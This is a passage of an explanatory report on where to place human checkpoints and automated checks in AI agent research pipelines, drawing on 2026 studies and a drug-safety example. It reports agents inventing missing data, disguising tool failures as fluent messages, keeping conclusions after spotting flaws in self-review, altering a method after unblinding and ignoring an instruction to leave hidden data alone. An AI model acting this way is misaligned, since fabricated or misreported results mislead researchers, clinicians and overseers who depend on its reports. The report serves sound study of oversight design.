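The 57% figure averages very different results. When stopping was forbidden, six of the models made up data in every run of two tasks and in no run of the third, which included a week of real measurements. GPT-5.2 made up no data in any of its 18 runs across both conditions, according to the detailed results, although the paper's abstract says that all seven models did. The rate therefore depends heavily on the model and on how much real data it has. The tasks were also designed to elicit invented data, so 57% is not an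 estimate of how often ordinary analyses contain it. The researchers labelled the results themselves and didn't measure how well their labels agreed.

For the Monday pipeline, the danger is that a download returns an empty file. The team should tell the agent that it may stop, because invented data is easier to catch when the agent discloses it. However, the agent may disclose it in a limitations section while presenting the invented numbers as results in the tables and recommendations. Yang and colleagues saw this repeatedly. A script that counts the rows before step 2 and stops the pipeline if there are none doesn't depend on the agent's honesty.

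*When Errors Become Narratives* (Wu, 2026) describes similar failures in daily use of a personal-assistant system that ran about 40 scheduled jobs. In some cases, a tool failed and the model turned the error into a fluent, believable message to the user. The system's 4,286 automated tests kept passing through most of the incidents. People reading the output caught roughly 70% of the silent failures that Wu knew about. This evidence comes from one system, and the 70% figure excludes any failure that nobody noticed.

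### Flaws that an agent finds and reports anyway

Asking an agent to review its own work helps only if the review changes the report. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (Fei, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested eight combinations of model and agent software on 100 research tasks each. The agents planned the study, searched the literature, ran the analysis, wrote the report and then reviewed it, with no human involved. In 660 of the 800 runs (82.5%), the agent identified a serious flaw in its own work and still reported the original conclusion. This was the most common of the 45 kinds of failure in the study. Crashes and other engineering faults made up only 7.9% of recorded failures, so a team that watches only for error messages would miss most of them.

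In one run, the agent compared a simple model for forecasting a building's heating and cooling load with a neural network. It reported that the simple model's error was 22.4% lower. But the neural network had barely learned anything. It explained under 8% of the variation in the data, and the agent itself noted that over 60% was typical. The agent wrote in its review that "the headline finding is therefore uninterpretable". It could have retrained the network or added a simple baseline with little work, but the abstract still opened with the 22.4% figure.

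An AI judge did the counting here too. It agreed well with human experts on a sample of 50 runs, scoring 0.75 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Fei and colleagues don't report agreement for each kind of failure, and they are less confident about the group that includes ignored self-reviews, so the 82.5% figure could be off by a fair amount. The pattern is probably real, though, because it was among the ten most common failures for seven of the eight combinations and matches the 19 runs in which Wang and colleagues saw agents acknowledge contrary evidence and continue.

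Fei and colleagues explain that the review is more text from the same model, and nothing in the software requires the report to change because of it. They suggest that the software could block a report until the agent changes either the result or the claim. They didn't test this, and an agent under such a rule might write milder reviews instead.

Some evidence supports enforcement from outside the agent. *Fail Loudly* (2026) found that silent errors persisted in a data-analysis agent that repeatedly checked its own work. The paper introduces a system that checks the analysis as it runs and, when it finds a conflict, rejects the work, sends it back with an explanation or makes a limited repair. On three sets of data-analysis tasks, this system reduced both silent errors and unanswered tasks. But such software can act only when it finds a conflict. In the duplicate example, nothing contradicts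 the ratio of 3 until somebody opens the 30 liver reports and compares them with each other.

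## Where should the human checkpoints go?

The faulty duplicate rule enters the Monday analysis at step 3. If a person checks only the finished report, they have to search the whole run to find the rule, and the agent then has to redo six of the eight steps. Checking every step for fifteen minutes makes the search short but takes two hours each Monday, mostly spent approving work that was already right. The run may also sit idle eight times until somebody is free.

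### Placing checks to save time

Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2026), in *When Should Users Check?*, turned this trade-off into a calculation. They first watched eight people supervise commercial agents on five tasks, such as booking travel and copying invoices into a spreadsheet. Most people followed the same routine:

1. Confirm: look at the result and decide whether it is right.
2. Diagnose: if it is wrong, read through the steps in order until the first mistake.
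3. Correct: tell the agent what to change.
4. Redo: wait while the agent repeats the work from that step onward.

A checkpoint partway through the pipeline makes it faster to diagnose an error and redo the work, because the reviewer only has to go back to the last step they approved. But it also gives the reviewer one more step to confirm.

Suppose a person has approved everything up to step i and will next check after step j. T[i,j] is the expected time from there to the end of the task:

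T[i,j] = confirm(j) + P(no error) × best(j) + Σ P(first error at m) × [diagnose(i+1 to m) + correct(m) + redo(m to j) + best(m−1)]

The sum runs over every step m from i+1 to j. The terms are:

- confirm(j): the time to decide whether the work up to step j is right.
- P(no error): the success rates of steps i+1 to j, multiplied together.
- best(j): the expected time from step j to the end if the person picks the best next checkpoint.
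- P(first error at m): the chance that every step before m succeeds and step m fails.
- diagnose(i+1 to m): the time to inspect the steps one by one until the first wrong one.
- correct(m): the time to explain the mistake to the agent.
- redo(m to j): the time the agent takes to repeat those steps.
- best(m−1): the expected time from the last good step, since the repeated steps can fail again.

T leaves out the agent's first pass through the steps, which takes the same time under any schedule. Zhou and colleagues also leave out correction time when they compare schedules, because somebody has to correct every error wherever the checkpoints are.

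Since best(j) depends on later checkpoints, the calculation starts at the end of the task, where there is always a check, and works backwards. In the paper's example, five steps have success rates of 0.7, 0.7, 0.9, 0.85 and 0.85, and each confirmation, diagnosis and repeated step takes one unit of time.

From step 4, only step 5 remains. The check adds 1 to the expected total, T. There is a 0.15 chance that step 5 is wrong, in which case diagnosing the error adds 1, redoing the step adds 1, and the person is back at step 4. So T = 1 + 0.15 × (2 + T), which gives T[4,5] = 1.3 ÷ 0.85, or about 1.53.

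From step 3, the person can wait until step 5 or check at step 4 first.

- Waiting until step 5: the check costs 1. With probability 0.15, step 4 is the first to fail, which costs 1 to diagnose and 2 to redo, and the person is back at step 3. With probability 0.85 × 0.15 = 0.1275, step 5 is the first to fail, which costs 2 to diagnose and 1 to redo, and leaves 1.53 still to come. So T = 1 + 0.15 × (3 + T) + 0.1275 × (3 + 1.53), and T[3,5] is about 2.39.
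- Checking at step 4: the check costs 1. With probability 0.85 the step is right and 1.53 remains. Otherwise the person spends 2 on diagnosis and redoing, and is back at step 3, where the best option costs 2.39. So T[3,4] = 1 + 0.85 × 1.53 + 0.15 × (2 + 2.39), or about 2.96.

Waiting gives a lower total because both remaining steps are fairly reliable. The same equation, worked back to the start, gives 9.7 units for a single check at the end, 9.0 for a check after every step, and 7.5 for the best schedule, which checks after steps 2 and 5. The early check comes right after the two least reliable steps.

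Zhou and colleagues' figure has an extra check after step 3 that their printed equation doesn't support. Under the equation, from step 2, checking next at step 3 costs 3.67 and going straight to step 5 costs 3.22. They may have used slightly different inputs for the figure. The figure and the equation agree from step 3 onward.

Their simulations also suggest that the number of checks matters more than their exact positions. They compared the model's schedule with schedules that placed checks at random, running each 5,000 times. Average time was high with very few checks, fell as checks were added, and rose again as they approached one per step. The model's schedule did only slightly better than the best random one, which had the same number of checks.

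### The 48-person study

Zhou and colleagues then asked 48 people, recruited from a university community, to supervise an agent on three kinds of task: filling a shopping cart, editing an image, and playing a cooking game. The tasks had 8, 12 and 16 steps. Each person did every kind of task twice, once with a check only at the end and once with the model's checkpoints. With the checkpoints, the average time fell 13.54%, from 265 seconds to 229, and 39 of the 48 people (81%) preferred them.

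The time saved depended on where the error was. Checkpoints cut the time by about 29% when the error came early and by about 2% when it came in the middle. When it came late, they increased the time by 4.5%, because there was no error to find in the early confirmations.

The researchers simulated the agent, using fixed speeds and planted errors. Six of each person's seven trials contained an error, so participants had more reason to look hard than a reviewer whose pipeline is usually right.

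About 78% of the total time measured was the agent working while the person waited, and that waiting matters less overnight. It matters little to a sleeping team if the agent repeats three steps, but a checkpoint during the night holds up the run until morning. For such a team, the time counted for each confirmation should include that delay, which pushes the model towards fewer checks.

### When the reviewer misses the error

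The model works only if reviewers recognize wrong work when they see it. Once the reviewer approves a step, the calculation also treats every earlier step as correct, so a mistaken approval ends the search.

Zhou and colleagues had already seen this fail in 5 of the 40 trials with the first eight people, where the person failed to identify an error. Two of these trials involved hotel bookings where the agent's choice was debatable. In the other three, people could tell that something was wrong with the result but couldn't find the first mistake, partly because they had expected the agent to fix it later.

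If each of the eight steps is right 98% of the time, about 15% of Monday runs will contain an error. A final reviewer who catches 80% of those errors leaves 3% of reports wrong, or one or two a year, while one who catches 20% leaves 12% wrong, or about six a year. A later section gives measured catch rates. Choosing a schedule only to save time would favour the worse reviewer, because nobody spends time fixing an error they don't notice.

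*From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) recommends judging oversight by what reviewers detect and how well the work recovers, instead of by whether an approval button exists.

Adding a second reviewer helps less than it seems to. Wang and colleagues point out that when two checks read the same inputs, the second is likely to miss many of the errors the first missed. If both reviewers catch 80% of errors and their misses are independent, 0.6% of reports go out wrong. If the second reviewer reads the same summary as the first and misses half of the errors the first missed, 1.5% go out wrong.

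An earlier checkpoint can work better because the reviewer sees different material. A reviewer comparing individual reports after step 3 has a decent chance of noticing that 30 reports describe only 10 patients, which is almost impossible to notice from the final report.

### What a time-saving schedule leaves out

In the model, the recommended number of checks falls as steps become more reliable. In a 16-step simulation, the recommendation was a checkpoint after nearly every step when each was right 70% of the time or less, and only one, at the end, when each was right 99% of the time. A single final check is also recommended for the Monday analysis. With eight steps at 98% and all costs equal to 1, the total cost is 2.6 units with that check alone and 2.9 with another added halfway.

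That is sensible if errors matter only because they take time to fix. But a wrong chart label and a comparison group that hides liver injuries may take equally long to fix, though the second could do far more harm. Zhou and colleagues recognise this and suggest that future work look at mandatory checkpoints for high-stakes actions, whatever the estimated accuracy.

The case for a mandatory checkpoint is clearest before an act that nobody can undo. An agent that asks afterwards is only notifying people, as *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* puts it. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (2026) recommends confirmation when the next action is irreversible, ambiguous or outside the ordinary scope of the task, and *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) adds actions that affect people other than the user. In the Monday analysis, almost everything before step 8 is a file that the agent can regenerate.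 Once the report is sent, the team can issue a correction, but a doctor may already have acted on the original.

Some choices also need review before anyone sees the outcome. Suppose the agent tries three comparison groups and gets ratios of 3.0, 1.9 and 1.5. A reviewer who sees all three can find a respectable pharmacological reason for choosing any of them and may, without intending to cheat, prefer the one that avoids an awkward investigation. If the reviewer approves the comparison group before the agent calculates any ratios, the results can't influence that choice. Clinical trials commonly fix their analysis plans before anyone learns which patients received which treatment, for the same reason. But a reviewer who hasn't seen the results can't notice a strange one that might point to an error, so a later check is still necessary.

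People's time should also go to choices that need judgement a script can't supply, such as whether a set of drugs makes a fair comparison, or whether two reports with different ages and spellings describe the same patient. Scripts can count rows, find impossible dates and confirm that a total matches its parts, and they do so equally well every week.

The other reason to stop is unusual input, and a team can't schedule those stops in advance. *Agent-Native Applications* (2026) distinguishes checkpoints fixed in the specification from requests made during a run, when an agent is uncertain or when the software coordinating the agents detects odd behaviour or rising costs. Similarly, in *Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026), the agent runs alone under normal conditions and halts when a defined risk signal appears.

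For the Monday analysis, a script could stop the run if the share of new reports from one country jumped from 5% to 40%. That is safer than relying on the agent to flag the change, because the agents in Wang and colleagues' failed runs often noticed contrary evidence and carried on. But the threshold shouldn't be too sensitive. *Agent-Native Applications* warns that reviews get worse when review requests come too often.

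### Should most of the checks come early?

Luo and Ding (2026), in *Nonuniformity Principle in Human-AI Coworking*, conclude that when the number of reviews is fixed, the gaps between them should never shrink as the work goes on. In a twelve-stage task, this rule would allow reviews after stages 2, 5 and 9, but not after stages 6, 9 and 11.

In their proof, Luo and Ding model the agent as trying to satisfy a person whose wishes it only partly knows. They assume that it understands those wishes better after each review, but strays further from them the longer it then works alone. They also assume that each review takes more effort than the last, because there is more to read. They tested the rule on writing literature reviews and building web pages.

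Data analysis fits these assumptions less well, although Luo and Ding mention it as an example of staged work. They assume that the expected error depends only on how many stages have passed since the last review, but some steps in the Monday analysis are much riskier than others. Zhou and colleagues simulated a task with a cluster of unreliable steps in the middle, and the best schedule put more checks there. When they instead made each confirmation more burdensome than the one before, the best schedule spaced the later checks further apart, as Luo and Ding's rule does. So checks should come early if the steps are similarly risky, but a step's risk matters more than its position.

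Separate evidence supports checking the instructions before the run starts. In Wang and colleagues' 95 failed runs, the first error usually came early. They also had Claude estimate which kinds of control could have observed and reached each error. It estimated that task rules fixed before the run could have reached the error in 64 of the failures, and human review in 31. A team can approve a written plan once and review it again only when it changes, which takes less work than a weekly checkpoint.

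### Checkpoints for the Monday analysis

These criteria lead to three weekly checkpoints:

| Checkpoint | When | What the reviewer opens | What the reviewer decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cases | After step 4 | Groups of similar reports, and the classifications the agent was least sure of | Whether each case is one patient with the right reaction |
| Comparison | After step 5, before any ratio exists | The list of comparison drugs, their known side effects, and the agent's reasons | Whether the comparison is fair |
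| Release | After step 8, before the report leaves the team | The report, the repeated fits, and both earlier decisions | Whether to send it, redo part of it or hold it |

In addition, scripts check the download after step 1 and stop the run if it is empty or looks unusual.

The case checkpoint should come after step 4, not step 3, so that one reviewer can check duplicates and classifications together. The reviewer should see groups of reports that share details such as a country, a treatment date or a manufacturing lot number, because they can't judge the removals from a log line such as "150 duplicates removed".

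The comparison drugs don't depend on the duplicate rule, so the agent can draw up the list while the cases await review, and the team can do both reviews in one morning. If each checkpoint takes 15 minutes, the total is 45 minutes a week, 30 more than a single review at the end.

The benefit of the extra half-hour depends on the catch rates. Suppose half of the errors concern the cases or the comparison group, and the final reviewer catches only 10% of those but 80% of the others. About 8% of reports then go out wrong, or roughly four a year. If reviewers at the two earlier checkpoints catch 80% of the case and comparison-group errors, the figure falls to about 3%, or between one and two a year. The team would have to measure these rates itself.

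### How much review does a reliability target require?

A pipeline that handles many separate cases can instead send only the doubtful ones to a person. In *READY or Not*, Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026) calculated how many cases that would be for 16 AI systems. The team, mostly at the data company Scale AI, used 750 questions about patients' medical records, such as whether somebody in intensive care developed a kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. Each system gave a verdict and stated its confidence as a percentage. Cases below a confidence threshold would go to a clinician.

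The reliability of the whole arrangement is:

R = c × a + (1 − c) × h

Here c is the share of cases accepted without review, a is the accuracy of those cases, and h is the chance that a reviewed case ends up right. Chatrath and colleagues chose each system's threshold on half of the cases and tested it on the other half. A system could pass only if the lower end of the uncertainty range for its reliability was at least 76%.

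GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 5 were almost equally accurate on their own, at 72.8% and 72.5%, but GPT-5.4 needed 39.2% of cases reviewed to pass, and Sonnet 5 only 29.6%. Sonnet 5's stated confidence was a better guide to its mistakes. When one of its right answers was compared with one of its wrong ones, the right answer had the higher confidence about 68% of the time, against 60% for GPT-5.4 and 50% by chance. By the formula, about 84% of Sonnet 5's answers accepted without review were correct, compared with 78% of GPT-5.4's.

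Across the 16 systems, accuracy barely correlated with how well a system's confidence separated right answers from wrong ones, so a team can't assume that the most accurate model will need the least supervision. Gemini 3.1 Pro used only five confidence values, and the only threshold that worked for it sent every case to a person.

No clinician reviewed any of these cases. Chatrath and colleagues instead assumed that 90% of reviewed cases would end up correct, so no arrangement in the study could exceed 90% reliability. This assumption also explains why every system needed review on more than 90% of cases by a target of 85%. The researchers picked thresholds that scored five points above the target as a safety margin. At a target of 85%, this meant aiming for 90%, which was possible only if nearly every case went to review.

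They did report what share of reviewed cases would have to end up right for each system to pass at 76%. Sonnet 5 needed 68%, GPT-5.4 needed 81% and GPT-5.6 Luna needed 89%. Real rates could well be lower than 90%, because the cases that go to review are the ones that were hard for the system.

The Monday analysis produces one report a week, so the team can't route reports this way. The method does suit step 4, which classifies every new report separately. The agent could send its lowest-confidence classifications to the case checkpoint, provided the team has first tested whether its confidence predicts accuracy. The reviewer should also see a few high-confidence classifications, since the agent may make a systematic mistake, such as filing jaundice under eye disorders, with high confidence every time.

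### When should a person take back control?

Fixed checkpoints give the same amount of supervision after a bad week as after a good one. In *When Should a Human Take Back Control?*, Yan, Roze and colleagues (2026) looked at whether supervision should depend on recent errors. They used a model first developed for events that come in clusters. Each incident raises the expected rate of further incidents, and this effect then fades, so the rate at any moment is a baseline plus what remains of the effects of past incidents.

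Knowing about earlier incidents improved predictions in both datasets, one of recorded coding-agent sessions and the other of 950 agent runs on tasks with conflicting goals. The evidence is preliminary because the coding test had only 52 incidents and provisional labels.

Yan and colleagues then simulated a project that could switch between an autonomous agent and a person working with AI help. The simulation penalized human time more than agent time and added a penalty for each handover, while checking made further errors less likely. They trained a program to decide when to switch, and it scored better than leaving either the agent or the person in charge throughout.

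The best amount of human control varied widely. When the project started under the agent, the person was in charge 0.9% of the time if errors triggered few further errors, 46.4% at the standard setting, and 73.6% if errors clustered strongly. Raising the fixed cost of human control by two-thirds cut the person's share from 76.0% to 13.7%. When handovers cost more, the project tended to stay in its starting mode. These percentages come from invented costs and shouldn't guide a real team, but their direction supports supervising more closely after an error, and for longer if a team's errors tend to come in groups.

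For instance, the drug-safety team might review all eight steps for a month after finding a bad comparison group. A serious incident calls for an immediate stop, which Yan and colleagues exclude from their model.

Returning to normal checking is harder. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) says that approval requirements can be relaxed once agents have demonstrated reliability. Yan and colleagues assume that the supervisor learns of each incident promptly, which isn't true of silent defects. If 15% of runs contain an error and the reviewer catches 80% of them, a weekly pipeline will go eight weeks without a discovered error about 36% of the time. If the reviewer catches only 20%, this will happen 78% of the time. The pipeline is equally unreliable in both cases, so a team that doesn't know its reviewers' catch rate can't tell how strongly eight weeks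 without a discovered error indicate reliability.

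## How do working research pipelines use human checkpoints?

The drug-safety team ended up with three checkpoints a week. Four research pipelines described in 2026 were set up differently. JFC, a particle physics pipeline, stops once for a person. A pipeline for medical reviews stops at five points, one for geography stops at up to nine, and one that re-analyses finance studies has no scheduled stops.

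### One stop, just before the answer

Moreno, Bright-Thonney and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agents Can Already Autonomously Perform Experimental High Energy Physics*, describe JFC (Just Furnish Context), which they built at MIT and CERN, the European particle-physics laboratory. They gave it archived collision data and a few sentences saying what to measure. JFC's agents then planned the analysis, wrote the code, estimated the uncertainties and drafted the paper. This takes JFC about ten hours, while a physicist typically needs years.

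Its one checkpoint depends on blinding, which means hiding the data where a particle would show up until the physicists have finalized their method. They develop the method on simulations and on other real data, then look at the hidden data, which they call unblinding. Suppose that, without blinding, they expect to count 100 collisions of some type if the particle doesn't exist, and they count 112. That is a weak hint, since chance alone moves such a count by about 10 in either direction. But they had to choose which collisions to keep and how to estimate the 100. If they try a few reasonable alternatives while watching the count, they may, without meaning to cheat, settle on one that gives 125 against 100 and believe they have found something.

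JFC's work has seven phases. Each one ends with a written artifact, and the next can't start until that artifact passes review.

| Phase | What the agents produce | Who reviews it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Strategy | A plan that says which data to hide and compares the method with two or three published analyses | Four agents |
| 2. Exploration | An inventory of the data and their quality | The same agent, plus a plot checker |
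| 3. Processing | The selected collisions, background estimates and tests of both | One reviewer, plus the plot checker |
| 4a. Expected results | The full statistical fit on artificial data, and a first draft | Five reviewers and an arbiter |
| 4b. Partial unblinding | The same fit on a random 10% of the hidden data | The same panel, then a person |
| 4c. Full unblinding | The fit on all the data | One reviewer, plus the plot checker |
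| 5. Documentation | The final report and figures | Six reviewers and an arbiter |

The 10% sample lets the person see whether the method behaves sensibly on real data. It gives away little about the answer, because a result from a tenth of the data is roughly three times as uncertain. (The drug-safety team couldn't copy this. A tenth of its 1,000 reports would include about three liver cases.)

After phase 4b the pipeline stops and sends the person a request containing:

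- a summary of the draft, including the method and the 10% results
- a checklist of seven conditions marked pass or fail, such as whether the fit recovers an artificial signal that the agents have added
- the machine reviewers' verdict, the number of revision rounds and any lesser problems that remain
- a comparison of the 10% results with what the agents expected
- the location of every file, for a closer look.

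The person can approve the work, request changes or halt the run. Approval starts phase 4c. A request for changes sends the agents back to phase 4b with the person's comments. The revised work must pass the machine review again before it returns to the person. If the person halts the run, JFC logs the reason and can't resume until that person has dealt with the problem.

By this point, the agents have made nearly every scientific choice. Someone who dislikes the strategy from phase 1 has no option to return directly to it and would probably have to halt the run. Because a run takes ten hours, halting wastes little agent time, but a person who has just read a finished draft may be reluctant to question the choices behind it.

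The pipeline hides the data through a standing instruction that agents not touch it until a person approves. Moreno and colleagues found that agents tend to ignore instructions buried in a long context, so locking the files would be safer.

### The panel of machine reviewers

A machine reviewer is a model or script that checks another model's work before that work moves to the next step. JFC has six machine reviewers and an arbiter that weighs their findings.

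The physics reviewer sees only the original request and the work itself. JFC withholds its rules and checklists from this reviewer so that it judges the analysis as an outsider would. The critical reviewer gets the rules and goes through them line by line. The constructive reviewer suggests improvements, and the other three check the citations, the page layout and the plots.

The plot checker runs code to look for impossible or alarming values, such as a negative number of collisions or an efficiency above 100%. These findings automatically block the phase, and the arbiter may not downgrade them. For everything else, the arbiter reads the reviews and the work, then passes the phase, sends it back or refers the problem upwards. The agent must address every blocking finding before it can continue.

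This is close to the remedy that Fei and colleagues suggested but didn't test, in which software blocks a report until the agent acts on its own criticism. The pipeline's approach helped in at least one case. A draft included the claim that the data ruled out some standard simulations "at high significance". The reviewers traced the claim to an oversimplified treatment of the uncertainties and forced the agent to drop it.

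But JFC's agents still left many problems unfixed after diagnosing them correctly, which Moreno and colleagues call the most characteristic feature of the agents' work. Some repairs would have needed a second study of similar size, and the framework can't force an agent to do one. The panel also runs on Claude Opus 4.8, the same model as the agent whose work it reviews. Each reviewer starts with no memory of earlier work, so it can't inherit that agent's reasoning, but it may well share the agent's misunderstandings.

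### What JFC got right and wrong

Moreno and colleagues report six analyses and compare nine of the resulting numbers with published values. Eight were within two standard deviations. The ninth, the width of the Z boson, was 3.4 standard deviations too low. The chance of a gap that large somewhere among nine sound measurements is about 0.6%, so luck is a poor explanation. In its report, the agent traced the gap to an imperfect correction for collisions that the selection had missed, but a panel of reviewers had passed the report anyway.

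Physicists could spot that error because they already knew the answer. JFC also measured a property of particle jets that, as far as the team knows, nobody had measured before in electron-positron collisions. There is no published value to compare that result with, and Moreno and colleagues present it as a candidate for others to check.

Some of the eight agreements are weak. JFC estimated the Higgs boson's signal strength at 1.20 ± 1.13, where 1 is the value predicted by standard theory and 0 means no signal. This agrees with the published value of 1.01 ± 0.41, but it is also only about one standard deviation from zero. The team attributes the large uncertainty mainly to the limited public data.

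That Higgs analysis also exposed a weakness in having only one checkpoint. The first fit to the full data gave 0.34 ± 1.20. The agent then noticed that the fit relied on an arbitrary guess, give or take 35%, about the size of the main background, even though the agent had already measured this background directly. Using the measurement moved the result to 1.20.

The new method is better physics, and the shift is smaller than the uncertainty. However, the agent changed the method after seeing the answer, and the change brought the answer closer to the expected one. Blinding is meant to prevent this. We can't know whether the agent would have questioned its guess if the first fit had given 1.0. The person at the checkpoint had apparently approved the analysis with the guess still in it. If any later change of method had required fresh approval, a person would have decided whether to make this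 one.

In the same analysis, the agent had written a faulty test of how well the fit matched the data. Every fit looked nearly perfect until the agent switched to a standard test, which the main fit only narrowly passed. The approval request includes the result of such a test, so anyone reviewing a request while the faulty test was in use would have been falsely reassured.

The team checked only two of the six analyses closely, and says that experts must validate any such result before treating it as science. Validation takes real effort because an expert who only skims one of JFC's reports typically can't tell it from a junior graduate student's.

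### Checkpoints throughout the work

Lin and Yeh's meta-pipe, the ten-stage pipeline for medical reviews mentioned earlier, has five mandatory human decisions:

1. Define the question and which studies are eligible.
2. Settle disagreements over which studies to include.
3. Choose between comparing treatments in pairs and comparing many at once.
4. Grade how certain the evidence is.
5. Interpret the results for patients.

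The paper's table of stages replaces the fifth decision on the list with a review of extracted data that the software has flagged. Elsewhere, Lin and Yeh require an expert to approve the search terms and a person to review each study's risk of bias. That makes eight human checkpoints, so a team that copied only the list of five would leave out three.

Most of these decisions need medical judgement, but the second offers less protection than it seems to, because the "disagreements" are between two passes by the same model over the same abstracts. If the model wrongly rejects a study both times, nobody looks at it. Lin and Yeh acknowledge that the comparison measures how stable the model's decisions are, not how accurate they are.

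NORA, the Night Owl Research Agent, does research with maps and other spatial data. In *NORA*, Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026) list nine points where the agent pauses. A person answers questions at the start, picks an idea, guides each round of machine review, approves the findings before the agent writes the paper, and confirms the submission. The other four pauses happen only when needed: for a password or very large download, for any plan to use synthetic data, for certain diagrams, and when the agent gets stuck.

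The pause before using synthetic data guards against inventing missing data, the problem described earlier. In a study of crime in Atlanta, NORA couldn't download the police records. It reported the gap, and the researcher supplied the official file, which contained 19,494 incidents.

Much of the useful human help came outside the nine pauses. In a study of flood risk in North Wildwood, New Jersey, NORA used old street-view photographs to measure how high the ground floors of houses were. The researcher stepped in about a dozen times, for example to point out the right code, stop unnecessary training and free up the computer's memory. When NORA requested access to an outside elevation database, the researcher refused and told it to use the elevations stored with the photographs, which changed how the study measured height.

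That human attention didn't prevent a basic sampling error. NORA took its list of buildings from OpenStreetMap, a volunteer-made map that was missing many of the town's buildings, and the gap affected every later statistic. None of the nine pauses is specifically for checking whether the data cover the right cases. The one for downloads concerns passwords and file sizes. The case checkpoint in the drug-safety team's plan covers part of this, but a script would have to detect reports that were missing altogether.

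NORA's pauses also differ from JFC's in what the person already knows. In two cases, the researcher chose the main claims after seeing the results. In the third case study, on hollows in the North Dakota landscape, the main measure missed a target set in advance, and the researcher endorsed a version of the paper built around other findings. The Atlanta researcher made a similar choice after a critical machine review. Both reports disclose the missed targets, so readers can judge these choices for themselves.

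Zhou, Huang and colleagues had six experts and three language models score the finished reports out of 10. For rigour, the experts gave an average of about 5 and the models about 8. The experts disagreed widely, with rigour scores for the flood study ranging from 1 to 8. Even so, a pipeline that let these models decide what was rigorous enough would have been far more lenient than most of the experts.

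### People only for the exceptions

In *An AI-Powered Multiverse Analysis of Empirical Finance Research*, Gao and Xiao (2026) had agents re-analyse 324 finance papers. Each paper used one of 13 natural experiments, which are outside events that affected some firms and not others, such as a law adopted in only some states. The agents rebuilt the data, tried to reproduce the paper's main result, and then re-estimated it under every combination of several defensible choices, typically 192 combinations.

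Gao and Xiao scheduled no human checkpoints in their pipeline for 324 papers. Three 15-minute checkpoints per paper would have taken 243 hours of people's time. They divided the work among 18 roles, each with its own instructions and access only to the files it needs. No agent checks its own work. Between steps, scripts check, for example, whether the set of combinations is complete and whether the reproduced result is within 10% of the published one.

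The pipeline also includes a form of blinding. Agents that rebuild the data are not allowed to estimate the effect under study. Another agent must set the list of combinations and the statistical test before any agent runs an alternative. When a reproduction does not match the published number, the agent looking for the cause must write down each suspected error before testing whether correcting it changes the result.

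The researchers recorded where they stepped in:

| What the researchers did | Runs, out of 324 |
|---|---|
| Allowed an extra audit of a failed reproduction | 5 |
| Settled a question that the auditing agent couldn't | 2 |
| Decided where in the paper the main result was | 3 |
| Restarted a stage that had stopped | 91 |
| Discarded faulty output | 35 |

Only the ten decisions in the first three rows resemble a checkpoint. Most restarts followed a crash, the end of a session or a usage limit. But in 15 runs, the researchers restarted a stage that had used up its permitted attempts, which gave the agents more attempts and weakened a limit meant to stop them.

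On the first pass, agents auditing the code found errors that made the estimates unreliable in 49 papers, and less severe but still serious problems in 186. A paper could not pass until every error that made its estimates unreliable was fixed. After the first round, a serious problem triggered another repair only if the same audit had also found one of those worse errors. As a result, 108 serious problems, 14 of which could change an estimate, remained in 69 papers.

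Nobody knows how many errors the auditors missed. Besides reading the code, an auditor recalculates three combinations picked at random. If an error affects one combination in twenty, all three will be correct 86% of the time. In two runs, one of the scripts wrongly passed an incomplete set of combinations.

This makes the headline results harder to interpret. The agents reproduced 128 of 305 main results, or 42%. When they had the original authors' data or code, they reproduced 15 of 18. In most failures where a comparison was possible, the rebuilt sample was a different size from the published one. Many failures may therefore reflect the difficulty of rebuilding the data rather than a flaw in the original study.

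### How the four designs compare

| Pipeline | Human checkpoints | Where they come | What the person decides | What checks the rest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JFC | 1 | After a trial on 10% of the hidden data | Whether to reveal the full result | Six machine reviewers and an arbiter |
| meta-pipe | 5 listed, 8 in all | From defining the question to interpreting the results | Mostly medical and statistical judgements | Automatic quality checks |
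| NORA | 9, of which 4 arise only when needed | From the first idea to submission | Direction, access to data, and release | Separate reviewing agents |
| Finance re-analysis | None scheduled | When the agents can't settle a problem | How to resolve it | Eight script checks and auditing agents |

The number of checkpoints is a poor guide to how much a person controls. At JFC's single checkpoint, the person receives a defined set of evidence and can end the run, while some of NORA's nine checkpoints are closer to permission prompts. The placement model in the previous section chooses checkpoints by calculating expected time, but none of the four teams did this. Moreno and colleagues say they chose the make-up of their review panel by rule of thumb.

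The number of runs probably explains much of the difference. Someone doing a single study has time to discuss it with the agent at every turn, but nobody could do that for 324 papers. The drug-safety team easily has time for three reviews of its one weekly run, but it wouldn't if it took on fifty medicines.

### Do the checkpoints make results more accurate?

The best evidence for removing people comes from otto-SR, another system for medical reviews. *Automation of Systematic Reviews with Large Language Models* (Cao and colleagues, 2025) compared it with graduate-level researchers. When deciding which studies to include, otto-SR found 96.7% of the eligible ones and the researchers found 81.7%. Both correctly rejected about 98% of the rest. When copying data out of the studies, otto-SR was right 93.1% of the time and the researchers 79.7%.

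These numbers suggest that a badly designed checkpoint could make a review worse, because a reviewer who can overrule the agent can also remove correct work. If a search returned 10,000 articles, 100 of them eligible, otto-SR would accept about 97 of the 100, plus about 200 ineligible ones. Suppose a person then removed whatever looked ineligible from those roughly 300 articles. If they recognised 81.7% of eligible studies, and their errors were independent of otto-SR's, only about 79 of the 100 would remain. If the person instead searched the rejected articles and could only add to the list, the total would rise to about 99, but they would have to read 9,700 articles to find two or three more. A person would probably read 300 articles more carefully than 10,000, so the estimate of 79 may be too low.

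otto-SR's other results did involve people. Cao and colleagues used it to update 12 reviews from Cochrane, an organisation known for rigorous medical reviews, and it found 114 eligible studies where the original reviewers had found 64. Two people checked every discrepancy, and also the output behind the new statistical results, which changed the conclusion about significance in three reviews. A conference abstract, also titled *Automation of Systematic Reviews with Large Language Models*, describes the system's performance as "superhuman" and puts the time for the 12 reviews at two days.

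Results also vary between systems. *Closing the screening gap but not the writing gap* tested language models on two questions about liver disease, and the models found 82% to 93% of the relevant studies, which is closer to the human figure in Cao and colleagues' study. otto-SR had not been publicly released as of 2026, according to UBC Wiki's *Otto-SR*, so other teams couldn't run it on their own reviews.

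Sorting studies and copying numbers are tasks with right answers that can be looked up. otto-SR's scores are a strong argument against asking people to redo the sorting, but they provide little evidence about most of meta-pipe's checkpoints, which cover decisions such as choosing the question or judging what the results mean for patients.

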